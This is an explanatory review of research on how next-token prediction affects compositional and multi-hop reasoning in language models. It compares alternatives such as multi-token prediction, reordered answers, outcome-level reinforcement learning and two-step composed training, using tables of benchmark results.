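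The researchers could calculate R exactly because they generated the world themselves. It is 2.03 nats per two-hop sentence. The largest part, 1.37 nats, comes from the relation after "a's mother's". In the training set, only about two of the ten possible relations follow each such phrase. In the example above, a predictor that has memorised those two gives each a probability of 50% instead of 10%, which reduces its loss by ln 5, or 1.61 nats, per sentence.

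Another 0.35 nats comes from the second graph. The training set always continues "a's mother" with "is" for entities in that graph, never with "'s", so a network lowers its loss by learning that these entities do not occur in two-hop sentences. The remaining 0.31 nats comes from how often each phrase appears in the first graph.

Averaged over every token that counts towards the loss, R is 0.17 nats and the entropy is 0.52 nats. The reference predictor would therefore have a loss of about 0.69 nats, and memorising could remove about a quarter of it. Critics of next-token prediction have a point here, because the loss rewards learning regularities that exist only in the particular training text.

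### Removing the parts one at a time

Memorisation was not necessary for the decline. Zhang and Chen changed only the targets at the three open positions. Using the training frequencies as targets removes the noise, while using the reference probabilities removes both the noise and the pull towards memorising. The table gives average accuracy on second-graph questions over six runs. The last two columns repeat the test with rotary positions, which encode word order by rotating vectors.

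| Targets | Peak (%) | End (%) | Peak, rotary (%) | End, rotary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual tokens (ordinary next-token training) | 78 | 49 | 69 | 35 |
| Training frequencies | 93 | 73 | 83 | 63 |
| Reference probabilities | 93 | 58 | 89 | 32 |
| Answer only | 99 | 99 | 99 | 82 |

Removing the noise raised peak accuracy and delayed the decline. Removing the pull towards memorising brought no further gain, and accuracy still eventually fell. So the network lost the ability to compose even when its targets were the outputs of an ideal, fact-based predictor.

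The researchers next removed targets altogether, starting from the reference probabilities. When they dropped every target except the answer in the two-hop sentences, final accuracy stayed between 99% and 100% in all six runs. Dropping the same kind of targets from the single-fact sentences lowered accuracy from 58% to 41%, so those targets partly protect composition.

Most of the harm came from one target, the second relation, such as "birthplace" after "a's mother's". Removing only this target restored the score to 99%, and adding only this target to answer-only training cut the final score from 99% to 37%. When the targets were the actual tokens, however, removing the second relation raised the final score only from 49% to 61%, so the other targets also do harm in ordinary training.

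During the decline, the network still answered every single-fact question about the second graph, so it had not lost any facts. In 17 of 18 runs, the first hop still produced the right bridge for at least 86% of the questions, and writing the correct bridge into the slot by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 points. The network failed in the second pass, at the answer position, where it had b and "birthplace" but no longer reliably produced c. Zhang and Chen don't know how the other targets cause this. Switching off the penalty on large weights, holding the learning rate constant or changing another optimiser setting helped some runs, but none of these changes consistently stopped the decline.

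The experiment used only one sentence template, two hops and networks of about 3.4 million weights, trained for 3,000 passes over the same 20,000 sentences. Ordinary pretraining repeats most of its text far less, so it may never produce a decline that comes this late in training. Baton depends on "is" coming before every answer, which is rarely true of natural text. With rotary positions, even the answer-only networks lost some accuracy, so the next-token loss is not the only thing that can weaken composition. The experiment shows that this loss can remove an ability a network has already learned, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in commercial models.

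### The same limit in ordinary English

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether richer training text would help with multi-hop composition. They invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy, and details such as a birthday, university and employer. They then trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on biographies written in several wordings. For one group of people, the text could also include two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend, while the other group had only biographies.

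Networks trained on biographies alone correctly answered 97% to 100% of single-fact questions but almost no two-hop ones, and a model six times larger did no better. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding text about the first group. With the best method, accuracy was 76% on two-hop questions about people from that group who had not appeared in the later question-answering training. For the second group, accuracy was 1% or 2% under every method. A Llama-style network gave similar results.

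On its own, text that named the bridge ("X's friend is Y, and Y was born in...") left two-hop accuracy at 2% even for the first group, while statements that omitted the bridge gave 54% in English and 71% in a compact database notation. Learning to write out the intermediate step therefore didn't teach these networks to answer without writing it out.

Part of the 76% may be recall, since the pretraining text about those people already included two-hop statements. Wang and colleagues' account predicts the failure on the second group, because an ordinary transformer's upper layers would hold no copy of those people's facts. Karmim and colleagues didn't test looped networks or any other loss, so their result can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the objective. They also leave open whether long documents that mention related facts together could have the same effect as explicit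 two-hop statements.

### Pretrained models answering without written steps

Shortcuts are harder to rule out in large pretrained models. A model may correctly say where the Olympics were held in the year Scarlett Johansson was born because her name and the answer occurred together in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions where this might have happened. The models could still chain some facts without writing out the steps, but only for certain types of question.

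Researchers can also remove the shortcut by teaching an already trained model invented facts. However, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models were much worse at combining facts introduced this way than facts from pretraining, so a low score on invented facts may underestimate what a model can do with what it learned in pretraining.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) puts the facts in the prompt so that models don't need stored knowledge. Each prompt gives three people's birth years, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Even transformers with 8 billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens of public text, reached only about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared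 when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. All the models scored at least 99.1% on the one-hop version without unrelated text. Ordinary pretraining at this scale thus produced very little ability to combine facts without writing out the steps, even when the facts were in the prompt.

Commercial models have improved quickly. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions such as "What is the motto of the 35th US state to join the union?" and required them to answer immediately. It used question templates for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

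| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Adding a count from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. The extra tokens contain no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before it answers. There is a small chance that the Gemini figures are much too high, because the model's written reasoning can't be switched off and some of it may have gone undetected.

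OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. Subramani gave it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol a question about a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The models had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. They had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning. Subramani then made the question longer by describing the capital in increasingly roundabout ways.

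| How the question identifies the capital | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100 | 30 |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates from 24 prompts that Astra can chain about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can chain two or three. The sample is small. Subramani made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, but the individual facts are well known, and parts of some chains may have appeared in the training text. On a separate look-up task, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra followed chains of up to ten steps without error, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. That task appears to supply the links in the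 prompt, so it tests chaining but not recall.

One possible reason for the jump is looping. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, and that OpenAI's researchers said the company had limited how much it uses looping. Subramani suggests that repeated passes give the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, which is the advantage Kohli and colleagues found in their small networks. OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply more intelligent. The two models also differ in ways other than looping, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the architecture and how much from size, data or later training.

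## Changing what the model is trained to predict

To isolate the effect of the training target, researchers can train two copies of one network on the same text, with the same amount of computation, and change only what each copy has to predict. They then test both copies on combinations held out of training. If only the copy with the new target handles these combinations, next-token prediction was at least part of the reason the other copy failed. Comparing two commercial models can't isolate this effect, because too much else differs between them.

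Few published comparisons meet all these conditions. Extra targets usually require more computation. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, measured 26% more computation per token for a model that predicted three additional tokens, so training it on the same text as a next-token model gave it an advantage. Stopping both runs at a fixed point can make a difference in learning speed look like a difference in ability. If both copies start from a pretrained model, next-token training has already shaped them. Some studies change the text along with the target, and many test models on new examples of familiar kinds. Comparing training losses doesn't help, because they measure different things.

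### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens from each position. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, put several output heads on top of a transformer's shared layers. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on, and the training loss is the sum of the heads' losses. Each extra head was one transformer layer, and the researchers removed one shared layer for each, so the models they compared had the same number of weights. The model needs only the first head to generate text.

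Their argument for the method uses mutual information. Let X be the next token and Y the one after it. The entropy of X splits into a part that Y does not share and a part that it does:

H(X) = H(X|Y) + I(X;Y).

Two-token prediction adds the entropy of Y, which splits in the same way:

H(X) + H(Y) = H(X|Y) + 2 I(X;Y) + H(Y|X).

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Gloeckle and colleagues leave it out because the model has to predict Y given X at the next position anyway. The remaining terms count the mutual information twice, while next-token prediction counts it once.

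Two fair bits that agree 90% of the time have an entropy of 1 bit each and share 0.531 bits of information. Next-token prediction gives 0.469 + 0.531 = 1 bit, and two-token prediction gives 0.469 + 2 × 0.531 = 1.531 bits. The shared information makes up 53% of the first total and 69% of the second.

These are entropies of the text, though, and training can't lower them. If no text comes before the two bits, a model can only guess at both, so it learns nothing from the second target. The argument is stronger when earlier text contains a clue. Suppose a model can work out X from the earlier text, but only by combining two facts. Learning to combine them lowers the next-token loss by 1 bit, the whole entropy of X. Under the two-token loss, it also reduces the uncertainty about Y from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the loss falls by 1.531 bits. The extra 0.531 bits is the mutual information between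 X and Y, so there would be no extra reduction if Y were independent of X.

Multi-token prediction therefore gives more weight to choices that affect later tokens. In the path 50 → 31 → 9 → 75 → 28, a next-token model has one hard prediction to make, the 31, and can copy the rest. At 50, a four-token model has to predict 31, 9, 75 and 28 before it has read any of them, so it can't get from 31 to the goal by copying. With n-token prediction, Gloeckle and colleagues count n(n + 1)/2 loss terms that depend on such a choice, compared with n for a token that doesn't affect what follows. For four tokens, that is 10 terms against 4.

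The first head has the same ideal predictor as under the next-token loss. Multi-token prediction can only change which predictors the model learns on the way to that ideal, so it tests the claim about training.

### Results on code, language and arithmetic

The clearest gains were in programming. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of code and tested them on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. With one attempt per problem, the next-token model solved 30.0% and the four-token model 33.8%. Predicting six or eight tokens gave smaller gains. The gain was much larger for models that read and write single bytes, where the next-byte model solved 19.3%, the eight-byte model 32.3% and the 32-byte model 23.0%. The gain from predicting eight bytes fits the argument about shared information, because the letters of a word largely determine one another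 and a next-byte model can lower its loss a lot just by learning to spell.

The benefit also depended on model size. The table shows the percentage of MBPP problems solved in one attempt.

| Weights | Next token | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 |

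Results on ordinary language were weaker. On six standard tests, most of them multiple choice, the two-token model matched the next-token model and the four-token model did slightly worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the two-token model was clearly ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but behind it after 500 billion. The four-token model was behind at both points. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the extra targets help a model learn the necessary steps from limited data but hinder it once it has learned them, which would mean the gain was in learning speed.

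Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. They trained small models on children's stories and tested whether the models could complete a made-up two-token name that had already appeared. Two-token prediction made models with up to 30 million weights far better at this, but it gave no advantage to models with 100 million or more. Adding books to the training text also removed the advantage in all but the smallest models, so better data gave the same benefit as the new target.

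The study's closest test of composition used polynomial arithmetic. The training expressions combined up to five operations, such as adding two polynomials or substituting one into another, and the test included longer expressions. Multi-token prediction raised accuracy at every length, including lengths beyond those in training. It helped more than enlarging the network from 30 million to 100 million weights. Accuracy on the longer expressions was still low, and each condition had only two runs, but faster learning of familiar expressions can't alone explain the gain on longer ones.

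Path-finding gives stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues found that multi-token prediction consistently did better than next-token prediction at finding paths in artificial graphs. It also did better on Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, and on Boolean satisfiability, where it must find true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions. All these tasks require a search before the first token of the answer, which is when the extra targets should matter most.

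### Multi-token prediction in current models

Developers now use multi-token prediction widely. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it, and *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), which proposes a different additional target, adds Ling-V2. This is weak evidence that the method helps composition, because developers may have adopted it for speed alone. The extra heads draft several tokens ahead, and the first head checks the draft in a single step. Gloeckle and colleagues measured speeds up to three times higher.

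*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains. Before settling on its design, JetBrains trained a 14-billion-weight model on 105 billion tokens with and without one extra predicted token. Predicting the extra token raised the score on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, from 20.7% to 31.1% and lengthened training by 7%. Both versions solved 36.8% of MBPP. The GSM8K score rose by 3.0 points, while scores on two tests of common sense and science knowledge fell by 1.5 and 1.2. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain there is 17 problems, and the mixed results on the other tests suggest that part of it is luck.

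Teoh trained models of several sizes on about 31.5 billion tokens of web text. The table shows results for the largest, which has 1.2 billion weights. Perplexity is e to the power of the mean next-token loss, so lower is better. Before the last three tests, Teoh fine-tuned the models on code or mathematics, using only the next-token loss.

| Test | Next-token | Multi-token | Soft multi-token |
|---|---|---|---|
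| Perplexity on web text | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy without fine-tuning (%) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.3 |
| HumanEval, best of 64 attempts (%) | 39.0 | 40.9 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K (%) | 47.7 | 48.6 | 49.7 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics (%) | 24.8 | 23.2 | 25.0 |

Ordinary multi-token prediction raised the model's next-token loss by about 0.03 nats and left its average accuracy unchanged. It helped on code, had mixed effects on mathematics, and used more computation.

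The last column is for "soft" multi-token prediction, a change Teoh made after splitting the training signal in two. Suppose an extra head gives the actual token a probability of 0.3, and the first head gives it 0.8 once the model has read up to the position just before it. The extra head's error, 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, is the sum of 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The first part trains the extra head to anticipate what the model itself will predict later. The second part depends on which token happened to come next. In the real models, this second part made up about 80% of the signal to the shared layers and was roughly four times as noisy as the first. Soft multi-token prediction removes it from that signal. Zhang and Chen also found that the noise from actual tokens hurt composition in their two-hop experiment.

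The useful part of multi-token prediction trains a model to prepare earlier for what it would predict anyway. That could help composition, but Teoh and Kojic and colleagues used standard benchmarks, which can't show whether it did. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) adds that models with better scores may still rely on shortcuts that ignore the rules behind a task.

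Adding the extra heads after pretraining helps less than pretraining with them. Gloeckle and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with four-token prediction and found no significant improvement. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small pretrained models this way and gained about one point on average across six tests of mathematics and language understanding. Scores on some of those tests varied by much more than that between repeated runs.

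### Writing the answer in a different order

Changing the order of the tokens can make an answer easier to learn without changing the loss function. In 457 + 546 = 1003, the first digit of the sum depends on carrying through all three columns, while the last digit needs only 7 + 6. A model that writes the sum from left to right has to begin with the hardest digit. The lowest possible loss is zero in either order, because the question determines every digit.

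In *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule for choosing the order. It calculates the mutual information between the question and each answer position across all the training examples, and puts the position with the highest value first. It then treats that digit as part of the question and repeats the calculation for the remaining positions.

The researchers trained a small GPT-style model from scratch on each of six arithmetic tasks. They also tried every possible order to find the best one. The table shows accuracy in percent.

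| Task | Left to right | Reversed | Rule | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | 85.1 | 99.99 | 97.5 | 99.99 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 70.2 | 95.4 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| Multiplying three-digit numbers | 71.4 | 88.2 | 96.2 | 99.7 |
| Logarithm | 96.0 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| Greatest common divisor | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| Chickens and rabbits | 34.9 | 45.0 | 89.5 | 92.1 |
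| Average | 74.8 | 86.3 | 95.0 | 97.3 |

The last task, which gives the total number of heads and legs and asks how many chickens and rabbits there are, accounts for most of the rule's lead over reversed order. On the other five tasks, the rule averages 96.1% and reversed order averages 94.5%.

The phrase "most informative digit" is also a little misleading. The question determines each digit, so the mutual information between them is just the digit's entropy. The rule therefore puts the digit with the highest entropy first, however hard it is to work out. In the addition task, each of the last three digits of the sum is equally likely to be any of the ten digits. They all have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so the rule doesn't favour starting with the last one. That may be why reversed order did better on addition.

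None of the arithmetic tests systematically held out combinations. Yang and colleagues listed every possible example of each task and put a random 90% in the training set. Lake and Baroni's SCAN results showed that a high score on a random split is weak evidence of composition. Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy at the point in training where the best order levelled off, so slower orders might have caught up later. When they fine-tuned a pretrained mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights, the averages were much closer, at 92.2% left to right, 95.0% reversed and 96.0% with the rule. Every order eventually failed on multiplication of longer numbers.

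For ordinary text, where reordering is impractical, Yang and colleagues copied one word of each sentence to its beginning. This cut GPT-2's perplexity from 18.98 to 14.59. But the test sentences appear to have included the copied word, which gives the model a clue to the rest of the sentence, so the improvement may come from the clue rather than from better training.

Changing the order improved learning speed and accuracy on familiar kinds of problem. The evidence that order can affect composition comes from path-finding, where reversing the path turned one long search into a series of single lookups.

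### Filling in hidden words

Masked language models, such as BERT, learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Diffusion language models extend this by training on texts with anything from a few to all of the tokens hidden. They write by starting with a fully hidden text and filling it in over several rounds. In principle, such a model could complete the path to 28 by working backwards from the goal, one lookup at a time, without anyone choosing the order in advance. Frydenlund found that small models learned path-finding when some of the earlier path was hidden, which also suggests that this kind of training could help.

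Masked and next-token models are hard to compare fairly because masked models learn from fewer targets. Gloeckle and colleagues note that masked modelling and several related methods usually train on only about 15% of the tokens, so a next-token model gets more than six times as many targets from the same text. Nagar and colleagues' comparison of BERT with newer models doesn't favour masking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. There is too little evidence to tell whether masked or diffusion training would improve performance on held-out combinations.

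### Rewarding the whole answer

Next-token loss scores an answer one token at a time, so an answer with one fatal mistake in twenty tokens is still scored as mostly right. Reinforcement learning can instead reward an answer only if all of it is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu compared this kind of reward with ordinary token-level fine-tuning on two pretrained models, with 7 and 8 billion weights.

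In their method, the model writes eight answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. For this reason, the researchers first fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way.

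The experiments used SCAN, COGS and two tests in which a model turns questions into database queries. GeoQuery covers geography, and CFQ has test sets that combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Llama, token-level | Llama, rewarded | Qwen, token-level | Qwen, rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
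| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new query structures | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, average of three test sets | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

The rewarded models did better on every test, but usually by only one to four points. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for the right parts and the right structure, worked about as well as the simple one. The COGS scores may not measure composition, because Fu and Liu may have used the benchmark's ordinary test. They list 3,000 test sentences, while the COGS set of mismatched sentences has 21,000.

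Fu and Liu also examined the wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery. They took every three-token sequence in a wrong answer that did not also occur in the right answer, and measured how common it was in the training answers. The sequences from the token-level models' mistakes were more common, which suggests that these models fell back on familiar fragments more often, as critics of token-level training would expect.

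Reinforcement learning made models more likely to give a right answer that they could already produce, but it barely increased the number of questions they could solve in ten attempts. On the longer SCAN commands, Llama got 11.0% right in one attempt after token-level training and 18.6% after reinforcement learning, but both versions reached 23.8% with ten attempts. On the hardest CFQ set, the scores were 77.9% and 81.6% with one attempt, and 83.3% and 83.4% with ten.

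The rewarded models also received more training, since they started where the token-level models had finished. Continuing the token-level training with the same extra computation would be a fairer test.

### Training on steps taken together

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, found a much larger effect by training models to take two steps without being given the state in between. Their invented worlds have 1,024 numbered states and a few actions that move between them. In one world, the action R undoes the action L. The researchers held out 10% of one action's moves, choosing only moves that can be inferred from the rest. For example, if L leads from 9 to 5, then R must lead from 5 to 9.

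Both methods train the model on the same paths, such as "9, L, 5, R, 9", to predict the same states. Ordinary next-state training shows the 5 before the model predicts the final 9, so the model only has to learn where R leads from 5. Composed training hides the 5, much as Bachmann and Nagarajan's dummy tokens hid the earlier part of a path. The test is always to predict the result of a single held-out move.

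Networks given next-state training scored under 1% on three rules, while those given composed training averaged 96%. The rules were that one action undoes another, that the order of two actions doesn't matter, and that one action equals two others in a row. The result held for transformers and three other architectures. Larger networks and longer training did not improve the next-state scores.

A simple linear model shows why. Represent each state s by a vector x_s and each action a by a matrix M_a, and let another matrix U turn the result into a score for every possible next state. One-step training fits only U M_a x_s. Now choose any invertible matrix G, replace every M_a with G M_a, and replace U with U G⁻¹. Nothing changes in the predictions, because

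(U G⁻¹)(G M_a) x_s = U M_a x_s.

Suppose the matrices are single numbers, with L multiplying by 1/2, R by 2 and U by 1. L followed by R multiplies by 1, so R undoes L. With G = 3, L multiplies by 3/2, R by 6 and U by 1/3. Every one-step prediction stays the same, but L followed by R now multiplies by 9. Both models have the same one-step loss, so training on that loss does not favour the one in which R undoes L.

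Two-step training can tell them apart, because it also fits U M_b M_a x_s, the prediction after action a and then action b. This must have the same target as U M_b x_{a(s)}, the one-step prediction from the state that a leads to. The easiest way to satisfy both is for M_a x_s to equal x_{a(s)}. If it does, then M_R M_L x_u = x_u for every state u with a known path out and back. When there are enough such states, M_R M_L has to be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose L leads from t to s, so that x_s = M_L x_t. The held-out move back then follows:

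M_R x_s = M_R M_L x_t = x_t.

This shows what two-step training encourages, but not that the training always succeeds. In Detkov and Thomson's linear models, after two-step training, the vector after a step pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector of the state it led to (cosine similarity 0.89). After next-state training, the similarity was 0.00. Fu and colleagues found a related problem in their looped transformer, which could recall the bridge but represented it differently from the token that the next step needed.

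Both methods improved composition itself, but within limits. Neither taught the model that repeating one action several times returns to the start, unless the world had a suitable second action. Accuracy was 95% on held-out moves that followed directly from the training data, but 49% on moves that followed only from those, and 15% one stage further. Training on longer paths helped.

The equal losses also show that next-state training allowed the composing solution but did not favour it. The held-out moves never affected the training loss. Hiding the middle state, by contrast, changed which solutions fitted the data.

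Detkov and Thomson then fine-tuned pretrained language models on facts about renamed people, keeping the next-token loss and changing only the wording. One version of the text named the middle person, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also stated the single facts. The researchers then asked for relationships that the text had never stated in those words, such as who Dana's grandparent is. In four models with up to 4 billion weights, accuracy on grandparents was 73% with the wording that left out the middle person and almost zero with the other wording. Larger models trained on thousands of realistic articles averaged 81% when the middle person was left out and 0% when that person was named.

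But the first wording nearly states the answer. A model that has read "Charity Hopkins's mother's father was Andrew Ling" can name her maternal grandfather by knowing that a mother's father is a maternal grandfather, without combining two separate facts. When the researchers removed such paths for the held-out facts from one of the numbered worlds, the accuracy of composed training fell from 92% to 50%, still far above the 0% for next-state training. They did not repeat that check with the language models. Karmim and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution, since their two-hop statements helped with the people those statements covered but barely helped with anyone else.
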